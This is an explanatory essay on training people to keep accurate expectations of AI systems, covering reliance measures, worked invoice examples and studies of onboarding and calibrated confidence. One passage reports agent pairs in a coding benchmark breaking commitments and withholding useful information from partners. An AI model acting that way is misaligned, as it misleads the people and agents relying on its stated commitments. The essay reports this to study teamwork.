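# Training people and AI systems together, before and after shared tasks, to keep human expectations accurate

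## What calibrated expectations are and how they are measured

Training people and AI systems together, before or after they share a task, is meant to keep people's expectations of what the systems can do accurate. A person who receives an AI system's output, such as a diagnosis, a translation, or a yes-or-no answer, must decide whether to use it, reject it, or set it aside and do the work alone. She is responsible for the result, but she usually can't check every output in full because that would take as much work as doing the job without the system, so her decision depends on what she expects of it.

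For example, a bookkeeper must decide whether the expense on each invoice is tax-deductible, and a program shows its own yes-or-no answer beside the document.

### Expectation, trust and reliance

A person's *expectation of capability* is their belief about how likely the system is to be right on a given kind of case, such as a type of invoice. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents this as a function, m: x → {T, F}, which records whether the person trusts the system to solve each input x correctly. A perfect function would let the pair reach its highest performance, but real ones are rougher because people build them from limited contact with the system. The definition becomes more useful when a probability replaces the T or F. Expectations are then *calibrated* when they match the system's real success rates, overall and for each kind of case.

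*Trust* is an attitude, and it is broader than an expectation. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, define it as confidence in an entity, especially regarding the consequences of its actions. Following an older model by John Lee and Katrina See, they call trust calibrated to the extent that the judgement is accurate. People can base their trust on the machine's performance, or on beliefs about its method or its makers' purposes. The bookkeeper may trust the program because a reputable firm sells it, without having any view on how often it gets restaurant bills right.

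*Reliance* means using the machine's output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat it as behaviour and note that people also rely on machines to save time or effort, so reliance need not rise and fall with trust. On a busy afternoon the bookkeeper may accept answers she half doubts. *Over-reliance* means following the machine when it is wrong, as when she accepts a "yes" for a private dinner. *Under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right and would have helped, as when she overrules a correct "no". Earlier automation researchers called these misuse and disuse.

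Efforts to improve the bookkeeper's reliance on the program differ in timing. *Offline training* happens before or after the real task. For example, she might spend a morning on last year's invoices, deciding each one and then learning the right answer and whether the program had it (*outcome feedback*). *In-task calibration* happens during the work and gives her information about a particular output, such as a coloured flag beside a doubtful answer or the program's confidence score. *Co-training* is offline preparation in which the bookkeeper learns about the program and engineers also adjust the program to her. It is unrelated to the machine-learning method of the same name.

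### Average accuracy and accuracy by kind of case

Suppose that half the invoices are routine and half are unusual. The program is right on 95% of the routine ones and 55% of the unusual ones. The bookkeeper, working alone, is right on 75% of both. If she always follows the program, her accuracy is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75%,

which is what she would have managed without it. If she uses it on routine invoices only and decides the unusual ones herself, she reaches

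0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%.

A bookkeeper who knows only that the program is right three times in four has an accurate belief about its average, but that belief doesn't help her choose between the program's answer and her own on any particular invoice. The ten-point gain comes from knowing which kinds of invoice the program tends to get wrong. If she has this pattern backwards, following the program on unusual invoices and overruling it on routine ones, her accuracy drops to 65%.

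People with calibrated expectations still make errors. The careful bookkeeper still follows the program on the 5% of routine invoices where it is wrong, which is over-reliance by definition. She could avoid these errors only by recognising the program's individual mistakes. If her errors and the program's are independent, someone who always knew which of the two was right would score 93.75%, so knowing about the two kinds of invoice gives her a little over half of the possible improvement.

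Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into a measurement. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she ends with the machine's answer, given that it differs from her own:

γ = Pr[final answer = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ person's answer].

They then compare her score, B, with the scores of two ideal choosers. The first makes the best possible use of the available information and scores R. The second has the same information but must follow the machine exactly as often as she does, and scores Rᵐ. R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying on the machine too much or too little overall. Rᵐ − B, which they call discrimination loss, is the loss from following the machine on the wrong cases. They divide both losses by the most an ideal chooser could gain over the better of the person alone and the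 machine alone. In the invoice example, that maximum gain is ten points if the chooser can see only the kind of invoice. A bookkeeper who follows the program exactly as often as she should, but on randomly chosen invoices, stays at 75%, and her whole loss is discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they re-analysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with a machine's help. Bansal's team had suspected over-reliance. Participants did follow the machine more often than the ideal chooser would have, but Guo and colleagues found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall came from accepting the machine's answers on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' main method fits the ideal chooser to the same data used to score it, which overstates the chooser's performance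 and can inflate discrimination loss, but a coarser estimate led them to the same conclusions.

The two losses do not correspond neatly to two kinds of instruction. In a second experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw a statement of the machine's accuracy had lower discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, even though an overall accuracy figure gives no information about particular reviews.

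### Measures of reliance and of expectations

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition, which is to agree with the machine when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, but adds that the literature has not defined the term well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, still found the field fragmented. From 729 search results, they kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten compared only the final decision with the machine's advice. Another ten also used the person's first answer, given before seeing the advice. The other two used a "dominance" scheme, which classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the machine's influence helped or hurt.

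A larger batch of invoices shows why the choice matters. With the accuracies given above and independent errors, the bookkeeper and the program are both right on 900 of 1,600 invoices, only the program is right on 300, only the bookkeeper is right on 300, and both are wrong on 100. The table compares three ways of using the program.

| Measure | Always follows | Follows on routine invoices only | Follows equally often, at random |
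|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy: final decisions that are correct | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Agreement rate: final decisions that match the program's | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| Switching rate: disagreements in which she changes to the program's answer | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| Over-reliance rate: wrong outputs accepted | 100% | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| Under-reliance rate: right outputs rejected | 0% | 9% | 16% |
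| Relative AI reliance: switches when only the program is right | 100% | 63% | 37% |
| Relative self-reliance: keeps her answer when only she is right | 0% | 90% | 63% |

Agreement and switching rates are easy to collect, and eight of the 22 experiments reported each. But they cannot distinguish the last two columns, which differ by ten points of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works out an extreme case with a far wider gap, in which a machine is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows it equally often. The pair scores 100% if the person overrules the machine only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if the person overrules it only when it is right.

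Over-reliance and under-reliance rates come closer to what matters, but researchers calculate them in different ways. In the table, the over-reliance rate counts every wrong output that ends up as the final decision, including the 100 invoices on which the bookkeeper had already made the same mistake. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain why this is doubtful. When the person and the machine agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or reached the same view independently. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix instead counts the correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, and divides that count by the number of initial disagreements. For the bookkeeper who follows the program only on routine invoices, this formula gives 5%, compared with 32.5% in the table. Readers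 therefore need to check the denominator before comparing "over-reliance" across experiments.

The last two rows of the table avoid the ambiguity by using only disagreements. These measures originate in work by Max Schemmer and others, and they rest on four outcomes that von Felten and colleagues set out. When the bookkeeper's first answer is wrong and the machine's is right, she either switches (correct AI reliance) or keeps her answer (incorrect self-reliance). When hers is right and the machine's is wrong, she either keeps it (correct self-reliance) or switches (over-reliance). Relative AI reliance is the share of correct outcomes in the first situation, and relative self-reliance is the share in the second. A perfect judge would score 1 on both. The two ratios together show where a person has difficulty, which a single score does not. However, the method drops 1,000 of the 1,600 decisions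 in the invoice example, and it needs a first answer for every case. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collected first answers, but a bookkeeper who sees the program's answer as soon as she opens an invoice leaves no record of what she would have answered alone.

All these counts also score decisions in hindsight. If the bookkeeper rejects a routine output on a whim and it happens to be one of the 5% that are wrong, her decision counts as a success, although it was a poor one given the odds. This is part of why Guo and colleagues object to the common definition, which treats all errors alike, whether the machine and the person were about equally likely to be right or one was much more likely to be right than the other.

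Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported team accuracy, which is what an employer would care about but doesn't show why a team did well or badly. It rises when the machine improves, even if the person has learned nothing. Composite scores have a similar weakness, because they can rise simply when people accept more advice from a machine that is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to a machine's advice raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants were no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

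Questionnaires are easier to run than these methods, but they measure what people say about their trust and reliance, which can differ from what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not help much. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choosing. Those who felt that their trust matched the system's performance also reported relying on it more. The survey did not measure how well the systems performed, so, as Rehman acknowledges, it cannot show whether anyone's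 trust was calibrated.

The most direct way to measure expectations is to have people predict what the machine will get right or wrong, and some researchers propose grading teaching by how accurate those predictions are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this method with 203 online workers. Each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and after every set estimated their own score and that of another person or an AI system. Without feedback, participants rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, and other people only 0.8 points above. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less across types of problem. This second error matters more for the bookkeeper, because a person who thinks a machine is equally good at everything has no reason to treat unusual invoices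 differently. With feedback, people revised their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly afterwards. The language models in this experiment are long out of date, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about present expectations.

Tests of prediction also have limits. A person can correctly estimate that an AI system got nine of twelve answers right without knowing which three were wrong. She can also know where the system fails and still follow it because she is tired or in a hurry. Researchers therefore need to measure reliance as well as prediction before they can conclude that better expectations led to better decisions.

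All the measures except questionnaires, agreement rates and switching rates require a known right answer. Language models often produce long text that is partly correct or a matter of judgement, which Ibrahim and colleagues list as one reason over-reliance on them is hard to measure. Most of the existing evidence comes from settings that are easier to study. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

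### How much better calibration can be worth

The ten points in the invoice example depend on its numbers. Let p be the share of each kind of case, m the machine's accuracy on it and h the person's. If she can choose between the two answers only by the kind of case, the most she can gain over the better fixed habit (always the machine, or always herself) is

gain = Σ p · max(m, h) − max(Σ p · m, Σ p · h).

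The gain is positive only when the machine is better on some recognisable kinds of case and the person is better on others. If a stronger program is right on 99% of routine invoices and 85% of unusual ones, always following it gives 92% accuracy overall. The bookkeeper may still learn that the program is less accurate on unusual invoices, but this won't change her decisions, because she is even less accurate on them. Knowing the program's weaknesses would help again only if she could identify a narrower group of invoices on which she is more accurate than the program.

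People do not have to choose one answer outright, of course. They can weigh the machine's evidence against their own, and then a different mistake becomes possible. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a worker who faces a yes-or-no question. Her own evidence is a number, ℓ_H, which is positive if it favours "yes", negative if it favours "no", and larger the stronger it is (technically a log-likelihood ratio). The machine's evidence is a similar number, ℓ_A. She answers "yes" if the weighted sum

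w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A

is above zero. The right weights depend on the *overlap*, λ, which is the share of the machine's evidence that she already holds. Suppose that the bookkeeper and the program both go by the word "restaurant" on a receipt. The program's answer then adds little to what she knew. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she counts the same clue twice, an error that economists call correlation neglect. The model's other behavioural quantity is trust, β, a multiplier on the weight she gives the machine's evidence after allowing for whatever overlap she perceives. At β = 1 she applies no discount, and below 1 she gives the evidence too little weight.

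For a worker who ignores overlap entirely, the sum becomes ℓ_H + β ℓ_A, and the machine's help can leave her less accurate than she was alone. This happens when λ > 1 − β/2 and the machine's evidence is weak enough, specifically when

τ_A < τ_H (β + 2λ − 2) / β,

where τ_A and τ_H measure how informative the machine's evidence and her own are. With 90% overlap and full trust, any machine whose evidence is less than 0.8 times as informative as hers makes her worse. If she gives its evidence only half weight, the threshold falls to 0.6. Distrust partly protects her from double counting, and raising her trust to the level that the machine's record seems to justify would remove the protection. Full trust is therefore the wrong target for some pairs of people and machines, which complicates any training that aims only to make people trust an accurate machine more.

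Kong and colleagues split the worker's loss of accuracy, compared with ideal weighting, into a part due to misjudging the overlap and a part due to undertrust. They measured the second part in practice using ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of before-and-after answers from 315 workers.

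Help from the models raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%, but workers gave the machine's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.246 to 0.322). Team accuracy can therefore improve greatly even when people weight the evidence poorly. The underweighting seems at odds with Kelly and colleagues' finding that trivia players rated AI well above themselves. The two studies involved different people, tasks and models, but people may well think highly of a machine in general and still be reluctant to give up their own answers.

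The researchers simulated calibration to estimate how much accuracy it would recover. Whenever a worker's first answer differed from the model's, they replaced the worker's final choice with whichever answer was more likely to be correct, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on that question over repeated runs. With GPT-4o, this rule chose the model's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, from 85.1% to 87.7%. For Llama-3.1-8b, the paper's abstract describes the gain as "almost nothing", but the detailed results show the rule doing 1.4 points worse than the workers.

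The models' accuracy is part of the explanation. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time, so a worker who overruled it was usually making a mistake, and almost any push towards following it would have helped. Llama-3.1-8b alone scored 78.7%, about the same as the 79.5% that workers reached with it, so there was no general reason to follow it more. Kong and colleagues attribute the rest to the workers having more information than the rule. The rule used only two coarse numbers, while the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning. With the weaker model, this seems to have helped more than better weighting.

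Nobody in this study received any training, so 2.6 points is not an estimate of what a course would achieve. It could be too high because the rule knew how often the model got each question right, which no trainee could know so exactly. It could also be too low, since the rule could not read, as a trainee can. The figure for GPT-4o is also slightly below what workers would have scored by accepting every answer it gave. With that model, workers mainly lacked the readiness to follow a machine stronger than themselves, and a correct idea of its average accuracy might have given them most of that readiness. Llama-3.1-8b alone performed about as well as its users did with its help, so any improvement there would have to come from telling its good answers from its bad ones.

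## The argument for training outside the task

People can learn a machine's strengths and weaknesses by working with it. Several researchers have proposed that organisations teach this knowledge deliberately, before people start to rely on the machine and again as it changes. Most proposals come from military research, where the machine may be a drone or a targeting system and mistakes made while learning on the job can kill people.

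### The proposals

A committee of US experts wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) at the request of the Air Force Research Laboratory. Decades of team training had dealt almost entirely with teams of humans, and the committee found no training materials made specifically for teams that include AI. In Research Objective 9-3, it called for training that calibrates human expectations of autonomous teammates. It relied on 2021 research by Zhang and others, in which people often said they wanted such teammates to be at least as good as human ones, but the machines of the time could not do many basic things that teamwork requires. The committee therefore wanted training materials to cover not only procedures but also what the machine can do and what to expect of it.

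The committee also wanted teams to practise with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that they could cope when the real system failed. It favoured simulation, partly because trainees can meet events there that rarely occur in real work. Because an AI system may keep learning after people have trained with it, the committee wanted instructors to reassess the training constantly. It offered these ideas as an agenda for research and listed the effect of training on trust as an open gap. *Team Training in the Age of AI* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2025) still presented calibrating expectations as a challenge for the field.

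Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, had already complained that researchers put great effort into designing machines for people but little into preparing people to work with them. They worried more about people expecting a machine to behave like a human than about people expecting too much of it. In their example, a passenger in a self-driving car sees a truck swaying in the wind. The car stays in its lane, so she assumes it has not detected the danger and overrides it, perhaps failing to notice another obstacle the car had accounted for. They recommend training people and machines together so that people learn to predict what the machine will do.

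Dubrow and Orvis would also select people for certain traits, which fits badly with keeping expectations accurate. They favour agreeable people because they may accept a machine's suggestions without fully understanding how it reached them. That acceptance would make cooperation smoother but would also encourage over-reliance when the suggestions were wrong.

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) describes calibration as a process that continues for as long as the team works together. Its model has two loops. In the passive loop, each partner predicts how trustworthy the other is, weighs the risk, decides how far to rely on the other, and then compares the prediction with what happened. Each partner uses the difference to correct the next prediction. In the active loop, one partner infers that the other has a mistaken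 view of it and tries to correct that view. A robot can warn its partner before attempting a task it performs badly, and it can explain or apologise after an unexpected failure. However, a robot that keeps predicting failures that don't happen may lose trust it deserved.

These exchanges add up to what de Visser's group calls relationship equity, a running balance of good and bad experiences that affects how each partner interprets the next one. A partnership with a long history of good experiences can withstand a failure that would badly damage one with a poor history.

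The model only partly supports offline training, because most of this calibration takes place during the work. Some of its methods for reducing excessive trust could be used before the work starts, such as showing people what a failure looks like or giving them a record of past performance. The group think a new machine may especially need these methods, because people tend to start with high expectations. But de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, criticise approaches that work on only one side of the partnership, including training materials, for leaving out the quick adjustments people make to each other in real time. They want the person and the machine to adapt to each other continuously.

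In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) makes the most demanding proposal, comparing people in charge of opaque military AI to the handlers of combat dogs. A handler works with the dog throughout its training, because nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey. Wood argues that the future handlers of an AI system should likewise be present while engineers train it. They should learn what data it trains on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After each deployment, they should help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

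Wood offers a sketch, without experiments, and limits it to fields such as war and medicine. He thinks simple guidelines are enough for systems whose mistakes do little harm. Many users could not follow the full plan. The bookkeeper's firm, for example, buys a finished program, although she could still spend a morning trying to fool it. Wood also notes that a dog's mistake tends to belong to one dog in one situation, whereas many machines can run the same AI system and repeat the same fault. That makes the fault more dangerous, but one lesson about it can serve every handler.

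### Five premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument step by step, but their proposals depend on roughly the same reasoning:

1. People start with wrong expectations of the machine.
2. The machine's strengths and failures are stable enough to describe.
3. People can learn these strengths and failures and remember them.
4. What they learn changes their reliance on the machine at work.
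5. Cues during the task cannot do the whole job.

If all five premises hold, training outside the task can improve decisions in a way that better cues alone would not. Each is a factual claim that could be false.

The National Academies committee's evidence for wrong expectations is weaker than it looks, because someone who wants a machine to be as good as a colleague may know that it isn't. Kelly and colleagues' trivia players are better evidence, since they made estimates that the researchers could check, and they rated the AI too highly relative to themselves. The premise would be false if newcomers could already predict a machine's success on each kind of case as well as informed users can. It would also matter much less if ordinary use corrected people's errors before those errors did harm. Kelly's players learned quickly from feedback, but many jobs provide none, and even one early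 error with a weapon may be unacceptable.

A system's behaviour can be stable without being easy to describe, or the reverse. A program might fail on the same sort of invoice every month without anyone finding a rule that identifies those invoices. Or the rule might be clear in March but no longer work in June, after an update. *Behaviour descriptions*, a term from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), are statements of how a model performs on particular subgroups of cases. They are useful only if such subgroups exist and last. Dubrow and Orvis warn that some systems change radically from one day or even one hour to the next. Wood expects any system that adapts to its surroundings to remain partly unpredictable, above all in new environments.

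To test this premise, researchers could describe a machine's failures on one batch of cases and then check whether the description predicts its failures on a later batch from the same work. If the description predicted errors no better than the machine's average accuracy did, instructors could teach only the average. The argument therefore holds only where the machine is constantly reassessed, as the National Academies committee asked, and where instructors can revise a lesson before changes in the machine make it obsolete.

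A failure pattern can be too intricate for people to learn. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* points out that people's mental capacity is limited. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), from a research programme on explainable AI, describes failures that researchers planted in a system that fought simulated battles. One made the system stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Most people could memorise one such rule, but probably not fifty. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make for a better team than a complex one, which means giving up some of the machine's ability so that people can learn its limits.

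Wood thinks handlers need an intuitive "feel", less explicit than rules, for when the system is likely to misbehave. He compares it to a pet owner's sense that something is wrong with the animal. But he concedes in a footnote that the trust that comes with familiarity may not make people better at prediction, and that they also need some technical knowledge. A handler could therefore finish a long training course feeling that she knows the system when she has only got used to it. Trainers can check this by having her predict the system's performance on new cases, once straight after training and again after a delay typical of the job. The premise fails if trained people predict no better than untrained ones, or lose their advantage during the delay.

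Better predictions may not lead to better decisions. In de Visser's model, how far a person relies on a machine depends not only on her estimate of it but also on the risk, the history of the partnership, and any agreement about who checks what. Authority also matters. Wood gives his handlers the job of halting a strike they consider too dangerous, but a bookkeeper whose manager counts invoices per hour may have no time to act on her doubts. The premise would be false if trained people predicted the machine's errors better but still accepted and rejected the same outputs. It would be partly false if training changed how much they relied on the machine without making them more selective. For example, a course full of the program's mistakes might lead the bookkeeper to overrule it on routine and unusual invoices alike, so what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss would remain.

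Supporters of training need only claim that people will miss some errors even with useful cues. This is plausible because the machine itself produces many of the cues, and a high confidence score makes a wrong answer more misleading. Wood adds that explanations help only people who already have grounds to trust them, that they can create a false sense of security, and that a soldier may have no time to read them. Researchers could test the premise by giving the same cues to trained and untrained people. If both groups decided equally well, even on errors that the machine did not flag, training would add nothing. The 2023 criticism of one-sided methods is compatible with this premise, since training and real-time adjustment may each be insufficient alone.

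Even if all five premises hold, the improvement may be too small to justify the time spent on training, which an organisation could use for other things, such as getting a better machine.

### Repairing the machine instead

If engineers can describe a fault well enough to teach people about it, they may also be able to remove it. Suppose the bookkeeper's program often errs on invoices in foreign currencies. Her firm could run a course on this, but the vendor could also collect more examples and retrain the program, or add a line of code that sends every such invoice to her. The code would work from the first day, and nobody would have to remember anything. The failures that are easiest to teach are often also the easiest to guard against automatically, so this objection applies most to the failures that seemed best suited to training.

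One reply is that repair takes time, and the people who use a machine often have no power to change it. Another is that repair can make users' expectations inaccurate. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, cite a user study by Bansal and others in which a better AI model made the team perform worse. People who have learned where the old version fails may trust the new one in the wrong places, which is why *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* recommends that developers keep updates compatible with what users have learned.

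Some limits also cannot be fixed, because the machine lacks the necessary information. A doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that are not in any record, and the bookkeeper may know that the meals a client lists as business dinners are usually birthday meals. Retraining a model on the same documents will not supply this knowledge.

People who understand a machine's fault can sometimes work around it, and so get more use out of the machine than if they simply switched it off when the fault was likely. In the simulated battles, participants who had worked out a planted failure could position their units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quadrant, and the system then worked.

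The same work can also serve both repair and teaching. When Wood's handlers try to break a system during its development, they learn its limits and the engineers get a list of faults to fix. Teaching is then needed for fewer faults, but it still matters for those that nobody has fixed yet and those that a person can recognise but software cannot.

### Machines that report their own reliability

If a machine always indicated correctly whether its answer was right, the bookkeeper would need little training beyond being told to believe it. In practice, engineers aim for the weaker goal of calibrated confidence, which means, for instance, that 70% of the answers the machine gives with 70% confidence are right. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that calibration can be coarse or fine. With the accuracies used earlier, a program that reported 75% confidence on every invoice would be calibrated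 in the coarse sense, but its scores would be no more useful to the bookkeeper than its average accuracy.

Finer scores do not fully solve the problem. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a machine's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead any rational user. Rational here means that the user never becomes less inclined to answer "yes" as the machine's confidence in "yes" rises. In an invented example with 400 invoices, the program gives each invoice either a 30% or a 40% chance of being deductible, and the bookkeeper has already formed a tentative view of each. The table shows how many are in fact deductible.

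| Bookkeeper's first view | Program's score: 30% | Program's score: 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "no" | 0 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Leans towards "yes" | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

The scores are calibrated, since 60 of the 200 invoices in the left column are deductible (30%) and 80 of the 200 in the right column (40%). Her own leanings are informative too. But when she leans towards "yes", her best policy is to answer "yes" at the *lower* score and "no" at the higher one. She then gets 280 of the 400 right. If she treats a higher score as a stronger reason for "yes", as seems sensible, she can get at most 270. This happens because she has information that the program lacks, so its scores are right on average but wrong among the invoices where she leans towards "yes". The theorem proves that infinitely many such situations exist, but it does not show how common they are.

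Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's remedy is to adjust the machine. They call its confidence *aligned* with the person's if the true chance of "yes" never falls when either confidence rises. A rational user can then, in principle, make the best decisions. This adjustment is the machine's part of co-training, and it gives the person something simpler to learn.

She must still learn it. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, asked how much a decision-maker loses while she works out how to combine the two confidences. Their measure is *regret*, the total benefit she misses over T decisions compared with someone who used the best policy from the start. If her confidence has |H| levels and the machine's has |B|, then in the worst case any learner's expected regret grows at least in proportion to

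√(|H| · |B| · T).

With perfect alignment, a simple learning procedure keeps the regret to the order of

√(|H| · T · log T),

and the number of machine confidence levels drops out. With five levels of her own and 100 of the machine's, the learner without alignment may face 500 separate combinations. With alignment she needs only five cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence, above which she answers "yes".

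These results assume that the bookkeeper finds out the right answer after every decision, and people may learn less efficiently than the procedure does. The results still give a reason to practise beforehand. The mathematics is the same for practice and real work, but an employer would rather she made her early mistakes in practice. If she learns her cut-offs on last year's invoices, where the answers are known, those mistakes do no harm.

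A firm might instead use software to assign each case to the machine or the person, so that she never has to judge the machine. Nalisnick and colleagues show that such software must identify where each performs better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when she relies on information the software cannot observe. Better self-assessment by the machine would therefore reduce what she has to learn and shift the training from where the machine fails to how to read its scores, but she would still have to make some of the judgements herself.

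### Partners that do not understand teamwork

The National Academies committee raised a problem with its own programme. It wrote that autonomous team members "simply do not understand teamwork-related concepts", and that training should therefore focus on the task for now. Established methods such as cross-training, in which teammates learn each other's duties, and perturbation training, in which instructors disrupt a task so that the team must adapt, come from teams whose members all know what a team is. According to Asiala and McCarthy, some researchers reject the word "teammate" and prefer to call AI a tool.

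The objection matters less than it seems for calibrating expectations, because only the person has to understand what the training is for. The bookkeeper can learn the error pattern of a program that has no concept of a colleague, just as a handler can learn the habits of a dog. The objection does apply to methods in which the machine must model its partner, including de Visser's active loop, where a robot has to detect that someone has misjudged it.

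The committee's description of AI is also partly out of date. It listed autonomous agents' inability to fully understand natural language as an obstacle, but agents built on language models now take instructions and negotiate in natural language. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that several leading laboratories offer teams of coding agents, and that sufficiently capable agents can cooperate in simple economic settings, such as sharing a common resource.

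But agents that can discuss teamwork do not always practise it well. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of joint software development, pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent with the same workload. The paired agents failed to pass on useful information, broke commitments, and held wrong expectations about their partners. Some successful pairs did divide roles and negotiate firm commitments, which suggests that such systems have some grasp of teamwork.

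*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) gave teams of identical agents no practice together and scored their ordinary progress and coordination separately. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest scores for ordinary progress, 10.0% to 14.1% depending on difficulty, but only 4.0% to 7.0% for coordination. On the hardest setting, a smaller model coordinated better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes limited success when agents have to work out coordination through their own reasoning, and contrasts this with systems whose designers assign roles and communication rules in advance.

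Developers have since replaced the models in both tests, and the tests paired AI systems with each other, so they are weak evidence about how a current system works with a person. They do show that a system can be skilled at a task without being a good partner. In training, people who work with such agents therefore need to learn both how often an agent's answers are right and how often it does what it has agreed to do. An agent that talks fluently about dividing up the work may lead them to expect more than it delivers.

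## Teaching people where a machine fails

*Onboarding by failure pattern* means showing people, before they start work, which kinds of cases a machine tends to get wrong. Researchers identify them, describe each one, and let people practise on examples. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why this might help. In its model, generative AI is highly competent in some areas and often wrong in others, and users cannot tell at first which are which, so the system's value depends partly on whether they can find the reliable areas.

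The method works only if three of the premises from the last section are true: instructors can describe the machine's failures, people can learn the descriptions, and people then rely on the machine more selectively.

### Learning from chosen examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, started from a model of how people decide whether to rely on a machine. A person arrives with a habit, which the researchers call her prior. The bookkeeper, for instance, might use the program's answer whenever she is unsure of her own. In training she sees a few examples and learns from each whether she should have relied on the machine. Later, when a new case resembles some of those examples closely enough, she does what they taught her, giving the closest ones more weight. When it resembles none of them, she falls back on her habit:

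- if B(z) contains any examples, she follows their weighted vote;
- if B(z) is empty, she follows her habit, g₀(z).

Here z is the new case and B(z) is the set of remembered examples similar enough to it. Each example has its own similarity threshold, γ. The higher the threshold, the more similar a new case must be to the example before she applies its lesson.

With this model, a computer can choose the lessons. It needs past cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the person errs on each. It labels each case "rely" or "do it yourself", depending on whether the machine or the person is more likely to be right. It then repeatedly adds the example and threshold that would most reduce the simulated learner's errors. In the strict version, all the cases an example applies to must have the same label. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, for this version, the step-by-step search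 achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the error reduction possible with the best set of examples. The proof assumes a learner who generalises exactly as the model predicts.

In one test with an image classifier, four examples raised simulated learners' accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, close to the 97.9% that perfect choices would have given. In another simulation, information about where learners made mistakes improved the teaching much more than information about their habits. Taught learners ended 6.4 points short of perfect choices when the computer had full information about them, 6.9 points short when it lacked information about their habits, and 13.5 points short when it lacked information about their mistakes. With no teaching, the shortfall was 16.7 points.

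Real people may not generalise this way. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) asked people why a language model's answer to one question had changed how well they expected it to do on another. One wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question." Another expected the model to do badly because both answers could be found by searching online. They were reasoning from how hard a question seemed or where its answer might come from, and a computer's measure of similarity may capture neither. Machines can also be less consistent than the method assumes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident error on a similar-looking one.

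Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They had first analysed a leading question-answering model but found only a few small areas of error, so they used a simulated AI instead. For each of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, the simulated AI was either always right or always wrong. This made its pattern of errors much easier to learn than a real model's.

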